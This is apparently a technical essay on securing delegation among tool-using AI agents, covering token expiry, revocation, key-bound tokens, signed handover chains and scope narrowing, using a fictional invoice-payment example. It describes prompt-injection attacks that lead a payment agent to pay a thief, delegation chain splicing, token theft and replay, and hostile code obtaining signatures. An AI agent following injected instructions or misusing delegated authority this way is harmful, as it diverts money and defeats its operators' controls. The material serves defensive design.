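If the payment agent still has work to do when its ten-minute token expires, its software has to get a new one. It can repeat the token exchange or present a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. A thief with a usable refresh token can keep getting access tokens until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it.

Expiry requires no message, because the bank's tool server only has to compare the time in the token with its own clock. Revocation ends a token's validity early, so the tool server has to find out about it. *Provable Authority* (2026), which describes a protocol for checking authority at the moment of a transaction, notes that a signature and an expiry time don't show whether anyone has revoked the credential since it was issued. For that, the tool server needs a live answer or a recent signed status record.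 The protocol sets a maximum age for each piece of evidence and checks this limit at events such as the start of a payment.

Companies have more reasons to revoke an agent's credentials than an employee's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a finished task, a removed tool, a changed prompt or model, poisoned memory, a leaked credential, unusual calls and a detected injection. Suspending the invoice agent after every prompt change would delay a developer who slips a new account number into the prompt, at least until a second person reviews the change. The paper also distinguishes between suspending an agent, retiring it and deleting its records, so a company can act on a suspicion without losing the evidence.

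### Tying a token to a key

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server presents a certificate, a signed file that links a name to a public key. In mutual TLS the client also presents one, and proves during connection setup that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 8705) uses this to bind a token to the client's certificate. The authorization server puts a hash of the payment agent's certificate in the token. When the agent connects to the bank's tool server, the server hashes the certificate from that connection and compares the two values. If a thief presents the token with another certificate, the hashes won't match and the tool server must reject the request.

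The tool server has to request the certificate during connection setup, before it receives the token. Campbell and colleagues therefore expect most servers to require mutual TLS for everything at a given address.

DPoP (RFC 9449) works inside each web request instead, which suits programs that can't easily use mutual TLS, such as code running in a browser. As Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define it, the payment agent creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. For every request the agent signs a short proof, which contains:

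- the type of request and the address it goes to
- the time and a unique identifier
- a hash of the access token
- if the server demands it, a nonce, meaning an unpredictable value that the server has recently supplied.

The tool server checks that the key used to make the proof matches the one in the token, and that the proof is recent and was made for this request and token. It can also store proof identifiers to reject reused proofs, though this is harder when several machines serve the same address without sharing those records.

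A SPIFFE workload identity can be a certificate, which the payment agent can use for mutual TLS. But RFC 8705 requires the agent to use the same certificate at the bank as it used to obtain the token, and each time SPIRE renews the identity, the new certificate has a different hash. The agent therefore needs a new token whenever its certificate changes, which is a minor nuisance with ten-minute tokens and a larger one with day-long tokens.

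Binding also protects the company from the servers its agents use. An agent must send its token to each server, and a malicious mail server could try that token elsewhere, such as at the bank. The audience field should prevent this, but Fett and colleagues report that audience restrictions have proved too cumbersome for many deployments. A DPoP proof made for the mail server contains that server's address, so the bank would refuse it.

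DPoP has two gaps that matter for payments. First, the proof covers the address of a request but not its body, which contains the amount and the account number. A compromised gateway that decrypts the traffic could change the account number and forward the request, and the proof would still be valid. Second, an older server that doesn't recognize DPoP will probably accept a bound token as an ordinary bearer token, so a thief needs only one such server among those that accept the token.

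In a survey cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, Zhou and others found that over 40 percent of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered their tools without any authentication. They also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

### What ten minutes are worth to a thief

Suppose a thief copies the payment agent's bearer token ten minutes before it expires. At one payment every two seconds, the thief can make 600 / 2 = 300 payments. At 5,000 euros each, that comes to 1.5 million euros.

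| Time left on the token | Actions at one every two seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 |
| 10 minutes | 300 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 |
| 24 hours | 43,200 |

A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its life left, which is enough for 150 actions if the token lasts ten minutes. But code that waits for each new token can steal it as soon as it is issued and use it for the full ten minutes, which is plenty for an automated attack. Expiry is much more effective against slower attacks, such as when a thief finds the token in last week's log or buys it from someone else. Binding the token to its holder would reduce the number of actions to zero in all of these cases, provided that the thief has only the token.

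The calculation changes if the attacker stays inside the agent and can renew its credentials:

exposure = time until detection + time to revoke + remaining life of tokens already issued downstream

Suppose the company detects the attacker after three hours and needs five minutes to revoke the agent's access. Just before the revocation takes effect, the attacker obtains one last ten-minute token for an agent further down the chain. The exposure is 195 minutes, or 5,850 actions at 30 a minute. Halving the token's life to five minutes prevents 150 actions, less than 3 percent. Detecting the attacker in half the time prevents 2,700. Shorter tokens also force the attacker to renew more often. Each renewal gives the authorization server a chance to refuse and leaves an entry in its log, but this helps only if the company has given the server grounds for refusal or somebody reads the log.

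A company can also decide in advance when renewal must stop. In the invoice run, the orchestrator's token lasts an hour. An attacker who controls the orchestrator could keep obtaining payment tokens and assigning payments for that hour, and a ten-minute token issued in minute 59 would last until minute 69. If the orchestrator has no refresh token and can't restart the job without Alice, the attack ends within 70 minutes, or 2,100 actions, even if nobody notices it. The authorization server can remove the extra ten minutes by never issuing a token that expires later than the one used to obtain it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agents with keys in secure hardware, includes this rule.

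### Injection, hostile code and insiders

With prompt injection, an attacker gets the agent to use its own live token, and the agent's software signs the proof of possession. The 3,200-euro theft takes one request, so shortening the token's lifetime from ten minutes to one would not have prevented it.

Expiry still limits when an injection can work. If the company issues tokens only for the monthly job, the payment agent has no live credential when injected text reaches it between jobs. Binding the token to a key protects against the common mistake of leaving the token where the model can read it. An injection could then make the agent email the token to a thief, but the thief couldn't use it without the key.

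How well the binding protects against hostile code depends almost entirely on where the key is stored. If the key is in an ordinary file, the code can send both the key and the token to the attacker, and the binding gives no protection until the company replaces the key. Secure hardware can sign with a key without releasing it. The code can still get signatures from the hardware, and Fett and colleagues point out that the attacker could use the resulting proofs from another device. But this attack works only while the compromised machine is online, so the company can stop it by disconnecting the machine.

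The code can still request proofs dated in the future, take them away with the token, and use them after the machine has gone offline. A server can prevent this by requiring a fresh nonce in each proof, since nobody can sign a value that the server hasn't yet produced. Without nonces, short token lifetimes limit the damage, because each proof contains the hash of one particular token and is useless once that token expires.

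Code that can obtain new tokens is worse than code that only copies one. The stealer in Microsoft's package requested tokens from the platform in the machine's own name. Such code may also be able to have new tokens issued to a key the attacker chooses. Expiry still helps once the company has removed the code and blocked renewal, because any access tokens the attacker took will stop working on their own, while a copied password works until somebody changes it.

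An insider can exploit the same loophole without any hostile code. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls. Nonces prevent this too. When a developer or clerk loses access to the company's systems, any short-lived tokens they copied will expire within minutes.

Binding and expiry don't restrain an administrator who controls the authorization server, because that person chooses each token's expiry time and the key it is bound to. A departing administrator with a copy of the server's signing key could also prepare tokens with future issue dates, which would look newly issued when those dates arrived. To prevent this, the company has to replace the signing key or have the bank check that the authorization server has a record of each token. Binding and expiry still reduce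 the number of insiders who pose this risk, because those who can read a log or a backup but can't issue tokens get nothing of lasting use.

### The broker experiment

Dantuluri and Sundi tested these defences together in *Delegation Without Trust*. Their broker, about 160 lines of Python, combines an authorization server with an enforcement point. At each handover it issues a short-lived token, narrowed to the sub-task and bound to the receiving agent's workload identity. Only that agent can delegate further. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, holder, restrictions and revocation status.

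For comparison, they built a default runtime in which all agents share one broad bearer token and the model's own reasoning decides what to do. They ran four attacks on both systems:

| Attack | Default runtime | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text misuses an agent's legitimate authority (confused deputy) | succeeds | blocked |
| A thief replays a stolen token | succeeds | blocked |
| Planted text makes an agent use permissions outside its task | succeeds | blocked |
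| An attacker controls a sub-agent with too much authority | succeeds | blocked |

The confused deputy result covers only actions that break one of the token's restrictions, so a payment that stays within a valid grant would still be allowed even if it went to a thief.

They then made 11 direct attacks on the broker's design, and the broker resisted all of them. Two tried to forge a token, either from scratch or with a guessed secret. Others tried to remove a restriction, widen one, supply a malformed one, or gain broader authority through an exchange. The rest tried to bind a stolen token to a new holder, replay a stolen token unchanged, delegate a token the attacker didn't hold, or use a token that had expired or was derived from a revoked one.

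It also accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. The chance of guessing a valid signature is negligible in any sound scheme, so the test is a search for mistakes in the code that reads tokens. The result suggests an acceptance rate below about 1.5 in 100,000 for tokens generated this way, but that limit doesn't apply to tokens an attacker writes to exploit a mistake.

In the 2,000 synthetic scenarios, the blast radius fell from 8,100 reachable actions to 1.5 on average, entirely because the token's permissions were narrower. Expiry and holder binding did not contribute, because the attacker already controlled the rightful holder.

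The attacker succeeded in only one test, which paired a stolen token with the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi describe this as a stated assumption, not a flaw. That is fair, but the assumption is a large one, because holder binding stops an attacker with a stolen token only if they can't also pass for the agent.

The experiment also confirms that the broker refuses an expired token, but it doesn't measure how long an attacker who can renew tokens would keep access. Revocation takes effect immediately in this design because the same program revokes and checks tokens, whereas in Alice's chain another company would have to tell the bank about the revocation. The tests did not include a live model.

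The authors' employer, VotalAI, sells a product called LLM Shield that applies the same principles but relies on each customer's existing identity provider for holder binding, key rotation and revocation. The broker's results on those points therefore don't apply to LLM Shield. The authors haven't released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the attacks. The results are best read as showing that the parts work together.

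### When Alice withdraws her approval

Suppose Alice sees something odd at 10:00 and withdraws her approval. The authorization server stops issuing tokens for the job, but the payment agent received a ten-minute token at 9:58. A tool server that checks only signatures and expiry times will accept that token until 10:08.

Chiradeep (2026) described this problem on the OAuth working group's mailing list. Refresh tokens can make it worse, because an agent can refresh its access token without again presenting Alice's original token or the one that identified the agent in the exchange. Unless the authorization server checks Alice's consent at each refresh, as Chiradeep proposed, the agent can keep renewing its access token after she has withdrawn consent.

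Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that the standard already discourages refresh tokens in a token exchange. That is true, but the standard allows an exception for work that continues when the user is no longer present, and this describes a long-running agent rather well. Lombardo also pointed out that OAuth servers have several ways to learn about a revocation:

- With token introspection, the bank's tool server asks the authorization server whether a token is still active.
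- With a status list, it consults a published record of which tokens are still valid.
- With shared signals, the authorization server notifies it when something changes.

Chiradeep warns that consulting the authorization server at every handover adds a network trip and makes that server a single point of failure for all the agents. Introspection on every request has the same drawbacks. If the server is available 99.9 percent of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and during that time the bank must either refuse every payment or accept tokens that it can't check.

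A company could require a live check of a credential's revocation status for payments but accept a status up to a minute old for reading the mailbox. The one-minute limit would allow a thief about 30 more actions after a revocation, compared with up to 300 for a ten-minute token that nobody checks.

Heartbeats can cut off a whole branch of the chain. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a sub-agent's credential works only while the agent above it keeps sending heartbeats, which are recent proofs that it is still running. When the heartbeats stop, everything below that agent stops within a fixed time, which the paper calls the zombie window. This limit holds only if the clocks and keys are sound. A compromised orchestrator would keep sending heartbeats, so the company still needs a way to stop the orchestrator itself.

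*Agent Authenticator* uses holder binding to speed up revocation. The program that guards an agent's keys listens for shared signals and destroys the keys when a signal reports that the company's identity provider has revoked the agent. Tokens bound to those keys then fail, even at servers that received no notice of the revocation. However, an attacker who can block the signal from reaching the agent's machine can delay the destruction of the keys.

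### Jobs that outlast the token

Suppose the payment agent has scheduled 40 payments for the next morning. Alice then cancels the job. The payment agent confirms the cancellation, the authorization server revokes the token, and the agent's program exits. In the morning the bank still makes all 40 payments, because it checked the token only when it accepted them.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that even together, these signs don't show that an agent's authority has ended. In MCP and A2A, cancellation is a request to stop and doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Revoking a token doesn't revoke credentials already derived from it or recall messages from another company's queue.

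The proposed solution starts with a "cut" that permanently retires the original approval, so no server can issue or extend authority under it. Then each place where an action takes effect, such as the bank's payment system, installs a "fence" that blocks anything still relying on that approval, including work scheduled before the cut. Each action accepted before the fence went up gets a receipt, so the company knows which actions it failed to stop.

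The result is one of three verdicts: the approval is finished, it is known to be still in use somewhere, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. A timeout never counts as success. If a service offers no way to install a fence or to find out what it is still doing, the verdict is that there isn't enough evidence.

Cancelling Alice's work is harder if the payment agent also works for Bob. Shutting the agent down would interrupt Bob's payments, but leaving it running could let Alice's cancelled work continue under his name. Zhu and Wang allow a task to continue only if Bob's approval covers it independently and the system explicitly switches the task to that approval.

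The researchers tested the design in 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker program had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The late action went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the system rejected the action in both cases. It also rejected the action after a restart, and when another program was still working from out-of-date records. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes and caught all 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

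These tests ran the authors' own software on one machine, with harmless records standing in for payments. They show that the fence, not the cut, stops late actions. They can't show how often late actions occur in practice or whether a bank would install such a fence. Alice's company could usefully ask the bank whether it can cancel every scheduled payment that came from a particular approval.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that how much revocation can still prevent depends on how far an operation has got. The company can drop a payment that an agent has only planned. If a payment request timed out, the money may already have gone, so the company has to ask the bank before it counts the payment as stopped. If the invoice agent has already sent the mailbox's contents to a stranger, revoking its token only keeps it from sending more.

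## Signatures on each link of the chain

When the paper supplier complains that it hasn't been paid, Alice's company will want to know which agent introduced the thief's account number and which agents passed it on. Revoking tokens won't reveal this, but a signature on each link can help, because it leaves a record of that handover which anyone can check afterwards. Signatures can also prevent some attacks, but only if the bank's tool server checks them before it pays.

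### What one signature proves

Suppose the orchestrator's software writes a short record each time it delegates. The record for the 3,200-euro payment contains the names of both agents, the task, the limit, the time and a hash of the previous record. The software signs the record with the orchestrator's private key. The signature proves that this key signed exactly this text, and the hash shows which earlier delegation this one follows.

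The signature doesn't show who was controlling the orchestrator at the time, or whether the account number was right. It also doesn't show that the payment agent accepted the task, since only the orchestrator signed. Even if every record in the chain is valid, another could be missing.

Few agents produce even this much evidence. Dalugoda cites a 2025 index of 30 deployed agent systems, of which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

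### Who signs the handover

In an ordinary token exchange, only the authorization server signs the nested list of actors. No agent signs its own step, so the list is only as accurate as the information the server had when it issued the token.

HDP adds a signature for each handover. Each signature covers the signature on the person's original approval, every earlier handover with its signature, and the new handover. Changing an early record therefore invalidates that record and all later ones. Because version 0.1 uses the issuer's key for every signature, a valid signature shows that the issuer recorded the handover, not that the named agent made it.

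HDP also seems to leave the end of the chain unprotected. Each signature covers only the handovers before it, so if an agent deletes the last two records, the shorter chain still passes all seven required checks. Dalugoda claims that removing a record makes verification fail, but this is true only if a later record remains. An administrator can delete the last entries of a hash-linked log in the same way.

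Macaroons and Biscuit let any holder of a token add restrictions to it. A macaroon ends in a code that the issuer computes from a secret key. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new code from the old code and the restriction, and passes on only the new one. The server that checks the macaroon repeats these steps from the beginning, so it needs the secret key. Any server that can check a macaroon can therefore also forge one, as Prakash points out in *AIP* (2026). Biscuit avoids this problem with public-key signatures.

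Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit to record who delegated to whom. The first block of the token sets out what the person allows, and that person's system signs it. Each agent that delegates adds a block naming itself, the receiver and the purpose, and signs the block with its own key. In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attacks, while ordinary signed tokens missed two of the six types: exceeding the permitted number of handovers and leaving the purpose blank. Both break rules that AIP introduced and ordinary tokens don't have, so we can learn little about attackers from the comparison. An attacker can also get around the rule against blank purposes by giving a false one.

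*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also has the delegating agent sign, and it restricts every token to one session. A gateway checks the chain from the last token back to the first, which the company's policy engine signed. In controlled tests, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

Liu and Yu compare three designs. In two of them, only the company receiving a task signs, and in the third, both companies sign. The table shows whose key a thief would need to forge a handover under each design.

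| Design | Who signs a handover | Key that is enough to forge one |
|---|---|---|
| Nested list of actors | authorization server | the server's |
| HDP 0.1 | issuer of the approval | the issuer's |
| Macaroon | nobody by name | the secret held by any server that checks the token |
| AIP, AgentCap | agent that delegates | that agent's, along with a token it holds |
| Linked list, Merkle (Liu and Yu) | company that receives the task | the receiving company's |
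| Co-signed (Liu and Yu) | both companies | neither company's alone |

An attacker can get a false record from an honest authorization server without stealing any signing key, so protecting the server's key is not enough to secure the nested list.

### Chain splicing

Bob runs the payroll at Alice's company and has his own delegation chain. He signs in, a payroll orchestrator prepares the salaries, and a payroll agent pays them. The bank lets the payroll agent send up to 50,000 euros at a time.

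Now suppose that an attacker controls Alice's orchestrator. The attack has four steps:

1. The orchestrator already holds Alice's token, which it received when she signed in.
2. It obtains a valid token that identifies the payroll agent. The attacker might find one in a log that both chains share, or might control the payroll agent too and have it sign in.
3. It sends both tokens to the authorization server and requests an exchange, with Alice as the person represented and the payroll agent as the one acting for her.
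4. The server checks each token separately, finds both valid, and issues a new one. This token names Alice, the payroll agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as the previous actor.

The new token has a genuine signature, even though nobody at the company assigned the payroll agent to Alice's invoices. RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that the two tokens come from the same job. If the new token is a bearer token, the orchestrator can itself present it to the bank.

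If the bank keeps its limits in its own settings for each agent, it will now apply the payroll agent's 50,000-euro limit to Alice's invoices. The company should keep the limit in those settings, because they protect it against a dishonest administrator of the authorization server. It should also put the 5,000-euro limit in Alice's token and have the bank apply the lower of the two.

Chiradeep named this attack "delegation chain splicing" in February 2026, in a message to the OAuth working group of the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. The longer write-up accompanying the message, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, argues from the text of the standard and describes no test on a running server, so it doesn't show how many real servers would accept such a pair of tokens.

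The write-up also groups two cases that need different remedies. If the attacker has only copied the payroll agent's token, the new record names an agent that took no part. Requiring a fresh signature from the payroll agent would expose this. If the attacker controls both agents, the record correctly names who took part, but nobody gave permission. A signature from the payroll agent wouldn't help, because the attacker could supply it. The server would need a rule about which agents may work for Alice.

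### The argument on the mailing list

RFC 8693 partly addresses splicing by requiring a server that receives a token to base access decisions only on the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so on this view, anyone harmed by a false history should not have relied on it.

According to the write-up, people will rely on the chain record anyway. Auditors read the logs, and a false entry can lead them to blame the wrong agent. Some policies also depend on the number of handovers or on whether a person was involved, which amounts to access control.

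This reply is reasonable, but the attack itself supports a stronger one. In Alice's spliced token, the payroll agent is the current actor, so a bank that followed the standard exactly would still apply the wrong limit. In a similar example from the write-up, two companies use the same cloud service, and one company's agent appears in a token issued for the other. If the storage server goes by the customer named at the top of the token, the agent can read the other company's data.

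The write-up addresses two more objections. The first is that OAuth always assumes a trustworthy authorization server. But the server in this attack is honest, and the false information comes from an agent. The second is that unsigned steps let a company remove names for privacy. The write-up answers that a server could replace a removed step with a signed note that it removed something. Without that note, nobody can distinguish a redaction from a splice.

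Lombardo made the most substantial criticism and also answered Chiradeep's point about refresh tokens. He argued that accepting or refusing an exchange is a risk decision for each authorization server. Agents often choose their helpers during a job, so a server can't know in advance every agent that might legitimately need a token. He thought the standard's security section needed more guidance but doubted it needed more requirements.

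Chiradeep agreed about the complicated cases but replied that server developers can't weigh a risk they have never heard of. To his knowledge, no mainstream authorization server checks whether a delegation chain is consistent. He asked mainly for the specifications to name the attacks and to recommend checks where the same ones suit everybody. This request seems modest and doesn't conflict with Lombardo's position.

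Chiradeep had cited a 2025 vulnerability in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, as a precedent. Lombardo also pointed out that this vulnerability arose from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer a token belonged to, not from mismatched chains. Chiradeep accepted the correction, which leaves his argument without a real-world case.

### Audience and may_act checks

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who works on a related draft about agents acting for users, described a check her group was evaluating, which requires the audience of the first token to match the identity in the second. If Alice's token is marked for the payment agent, the server refuses to combine it with the payroll agent's token. In the invoice run, the orchestrator's token has the authorization server as its audience, so the company would have to add a step in which the server marks the token for the next agent.

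That extra step is also the weak point, because the compromised orchestrator can first ask the server to mark Alice's token for the payroll agent. If the server does so without checking whether the orchestrator is allowed to involve that agent, the two tokens match and the splice succeeds. This gap worried Chiradeep the most of those he listed.

The other check uses "may_act", an optional field defined in RFC 8693 that lists who may act for the person. If Alice's token lists only the invoice agent and the payment agent, the server refuses the payroll agent. But the field identifies only the agent, not the job, so an attacker could still use a token that the payment agent had obtained for somebody else's work.

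Chiradeep recommended using both checks, along with a policy decision at each handover. Dissanayaka suggested that the server could approve an agent because it belongs to a highly trusted group, or send the user a request on their phone when the risk is high. She also warned that listing every possible helper in advance would make tokens enormous. This is a problem for agents that find one another during a job, but Alice's company knows all of its agents and could use a fixed list.

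Several practical details can defeat the audience check:

- A busy agent may run as many copies. A token marked for "agent-x-service" won't match a copy that identifies itself as "agent-x-instance-47" unless the server knows that they belong together.
- A token with several audiences will match several agents.
- A token with no audience gives the server nothing to compare.
- When a chain crosses two authorization servers, the second can't tell whether the first made the check.

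Neither check would stop the compromised orchestrator from telling the payment agent to pay the thief. The orchestrator is allowed to assign that agent work, so the tokens match.

### The drafts in progress

Lombardo and Chiradeep agreed that a fix belonged in a separate specification, not in RFC 8693. In June 2026, two groups published drafts of such a specification. Both are individual proposals, which anyone can submit and the IETF does not endorse. They expire on 8 and 17 December 2026 unless their authors renew or replace them. A company that wants either design soon will probably have to build it itself.

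In the draft by Liu and colleagues, the authorization server signs a record of each handover, and the delegating agent can add its own signature. The bank checks that the agent receiving a task in one record is the agent delegating it in the next, and that permissions never grow. The server also signs the whole token, so an agent can't delete records from the end.

These checks probably wouldn't expose Alice's spliced token. The compromised orchestrator did request the handover, so the server would record an unbroken chain, and the orchestrator would sign the handover. If the company required that signature, investigators would at least have proof of which agent's key signed the handover to the payroll agent.

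*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker and a stronger form of evidence. In the weaker, the bank relies on the authorization server's account of the chain. In the stronger, an agent joins the chain only when it acts, and it must sign a proof of its own step. Each job also has an identifier that stays the same throughout. An attacker with only a copy of the payroll agent's token shouldn't be able to produce that proof for Alice's job, but an attacker who controlled the payroll agent could.

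Their draft also answers the privacy objection by letting a company disclose the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor, while keeping signed evidence of the undisclosed steps. The safety of the task itself is outside the draft's scope, so a fully documented chain can still deliver an order to pay a thief.

### A stolen key on the receiving side

In a splice, the agent passing on the work lies about who received it. The receiver can also lie about who sent the work. The thief who steals the signing key of an outside company that hosts the payment agent does this by claiming that Alice's orchestrator ordered a payment.

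Liu and Yu tested three kinds of record against this lie. In a signed linked list, each new record contains a hash of the record before it, and the company receiving the task signs the new record. The thief can take any genuine record from the orchestrator, compute its hash, put the hash in a new record, and sign that record with the stolen key. Every check passes because the format doesn't require Alice's company to approve the connection.

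The second design uses a Merkle root, a single value computed from all the records so far. The root allows short proofs that a record belongs to the chain, but it doesn't stop the thief, who can compute the new root as easily as the hash.

In the third design, both companies sign the same text, which covers the hash of the earlier record and every field of the new one. The thief can't sign for Alice's company, so the claim fails. Liu and Yu prove that forging such a handover with one stolen key would require breaking the signature scheme or the hash function. In the other two designs, a thief who has the receiving company's key always succeeds.

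| Stolen key | What the thief tries to do | Linked list | Merkle | Co-signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving company's | claim that another company delegated a task | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| One company's | rewrite later handovers among that company's own agents | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Both companies' | invent a handover between them | accepted | accepted | accepted |

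The second row matters most for Alice's original setup, in which one company hosts all three agents. In Liu and Yu's design, the hosting company signs for all its agents with one key, so co-signing adds nothing until a handover leaves the company. To get a similar benefit internally, Alice's company would have to give each agent its own key and keep the keys on separate machines.

Co-signing also helps against the simpler form of splicing, in which the delegating agent lies and the missing signature is the receiver's rather than, as in the present case, the delegating agent's. Requiring both signatures exposes either lie, as long as the attacker can use only one of the two keys.

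Liu and Yu designed their records for investigating incidents afterward. A bank could also use them to prevent incidents by refusing any payment that arrived without both signatures, but it would have to check the chain each time.

They also tested their checking software with 27,000 altered or invalid chains, and it accepted none. This shows the software enforces the rules they wrote for it. As they acknowledge, the test doesn't measure how hard the designs are to break.

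### What the signatures cost

In a test on one laptop, checking a chain of five records took an average of 24 microseconds for the linked list, 73 for the Merkle design and 499 for co-signing. Liu and Yu also ran a complete job, in which one agent found another through A2A, the second called an MCP tool, and a local language model wrote the answer. They repeated it 30 times for each condition:

| Evidence | Average time per job | Size of the evidence |
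|---|---|---|
| None | 770.8 ms | none |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes |
| Co-signed | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes |

The linked list requires less work than co-signing but took longer, so some of these differences must be noise. The language model took about 681 milliseconds of the co-signed job. On three Amazon servers in separate data centres, creating a co-signed record took 3.7 milliseconds and checking everything took 5.0 milliseconds. Those figures exclude encrypted connections and a dedicated key-management service, both of which a company would probably use in practice.

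Other designs add similarly little time. Prakash measured 2.35 milliseconds of overhead in a job that took about 2.7 seconds, though over only ten runs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of about 0.15 milliseconds for a chain of three levels.

Size could become a problem sooner than speed. Liu and colleagues estimate that each record in their draft adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to a token. At their recommended default maximum of five handovers, the records would add as much as 5 kilobytes, and many web proxies reject headers larger than 8 kilobytes. The token could instead refer to a chain stored at the authorization server, but then the bank would have to fetch it.

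Co-signing also requires the delegating company to be online at the moment of the handover, a drawback the timings don't measure. If the company refuses to sign or doesn't answer in time, the handover fails and Alice's invoices are delayed.

### Signing what an agent returns

The records described so far show how the authority to pay reached the payment agent, but not what the invoice agent reported to the orchestrator, which is where the thief's account number came from. Liu and Yu therefore sign the outputs as well. Whenever an agent releases a result, the software hosting the agent hashes the exact text and signs a record containing that hash, the time and a reference to the handover.

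Suppose the report the orchestrator receives from the invoice agent and the payment order both contain the thief's number. The signed output shows that the number was already in the report when the invoice agent released it. If the report had contained the right number, investigators would look at the orchestrator instead. They need the report's original text to make this comparison, because they can't recover it from a hash.

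The hosting software holds the signing key, and the model can't access it, so a hijacked model can't sign a second, innocent version of its report afterwards. But the software signs whatever the model releases, so a false account number still gets a valid signature.

A set of signed outputs may also be incomplete or out of order. Liu and Yu's prototype has no sequence numbers, so valid signatures don't reveal either problem. A company that signed every message in a long conversation would have to add sequence numbers.

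AIP instead lets an agent that has finished its work add a block to the token with a hash of the result and the cost. By default the agent reports these itself, and Prakash notes that a dishonest agent can make up both. The delegating agent or an outside reviewer can also check the result and sign, but version 1 doesn't require it. At Alice's company, a reviewer who only checked the report against the invoice would approve the thief's number. The reviewer would have to compare that number with the supplier's details in the company's books.

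### What each attacker can still sign

Per-link signatures do very little to prevent prompt injection, because the agents' software signs the handovers that carry the thief's account number just as it signs any others. Dalugoda points out that HDP can detect an action that has no handover, but not a real handover with a misleading description.

On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions, AgentCap cut the attackers' success rate from 33.2 percent to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 45.6 to 5.1 percent with GPT-4o. Signed delegation probably contributed nothing to these results, because the benchmark tests one agent at a time. AgentCap also checks each tool request against a policy, and it can reject a payment if the recipient's details come only from untrusted text. The signatures are more useful after an injection, when investigators can use signed outputs to trace the attack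 back to the agent that read the invoice.

Hostile code inside an agent can sign as that agent. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design paper without measurements, proposes that the operating system's kernel protect each agent's key. As with secure hardware, hostile code can't copy the key but can still get signatures that the bank can't tell from legitimate ones.

Giving each agent its own key prevents malicious code in one agent from signing for the others. A credential stealer in the invoice agent, for example, couldn't sign a handover from the orchestrator to the payment agent unless it also had access to the orchestrator's key.

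Once the company finds the code, it has to doubt everything that agent has signed since the break-in. If the code copied the key, earlier dates aren't reliable either, because the thief can put any date on a new record. If the company's log includes these records, the company can check the dates using the hashes it sends to its accountant. A record dated before the break-in but not covered by any of those hashes is probably a forgery.

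If a chain uses the nested list of actors or HDP 0.1, an insider with the issuer's key can write an entire false history. AIP and AgentCap make this harder because other agents' keys sign the later handovers, but the insider can still invent Alice's approval at the start of the chain. An administrator who controls the register of public keys can also add their own key, and Liu and Yu warn that nobody could then tell the new participant from a legitimate one.

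A second signature helps against this insider only if it is mandatory. In the draft by Liu and colleagues, the delegating agent's signature would stop a dishonest authorization server from inventing handovers by itself, but it is optional. The insider could leave it out, and a bank that followed the draft's minimum rules would accept the record.

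## Narrowing authority at each step and checking actions outside the model

An attacker who can sign as the payment agent still has only the payment agent's authority. The extent of that authority depends on what each handover passed on and on whether software outside the model checks every request against those limits. Muruaga's design narrows authority at each handover and checks every request outside the model. It comes with a proof that no agent in the chain can exceed the authority of the agent that delegated to it.

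### What a scope contains

Muruaga describes a link's authority as a scope with four parts:

- R, the resources the link may touch, such as the invoice mailbox
- A, the types of action it may take, such as reading or paying
- D, the classes of data it may handle, such as invoices or personnel records
- X, the combinations of actions that nobody may complete within one session.

When one link delegates to another, the gateway combines the first link's scope with the scope that the receiving agent's role allows:

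S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sign ∩ keeps only what appears in both lists, while ∪ keeps everything that appears in either. Each step along the chain can therefore only remove permissions and add prohibitions, and the agents take no part in the calculation.

Suppose the invoice agent also works on other jobs, for which its role lets it read supplier contracts and delete old files. The rule gives it the following scope for Alice's job:

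| | Orchestrator has | Invoice agent's role allows | Invoice agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | mailbox, bank account | mailbox, contracts folder | mailbox |
| Actions | read, pay | read, delete | read |
| Data | invoices, payment details | invoices, contracts | invoices |
| Forbidden | read confidential data + send outside | read + delete | both pairs |

The invoice agent loses access to the contracts folder because the orchestrator had no such access to pass on. The ban on reading and then deleting stays on the list, although it has no effect on an agent that can't delete anything. The same calculation leaves the payment agent with the bank account and the action "pay".

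These lists are fairly coarse. The gateway checks resources and actions separately, so a scope that contains "read", "pay", the mailbox and the bank account also allows the orchestrator to read the bank account. The company can prevent this with an optional map of which actions are allowed on which resources. Like an ordinary OAuth permission, the scope also can't include an amount or an account number.

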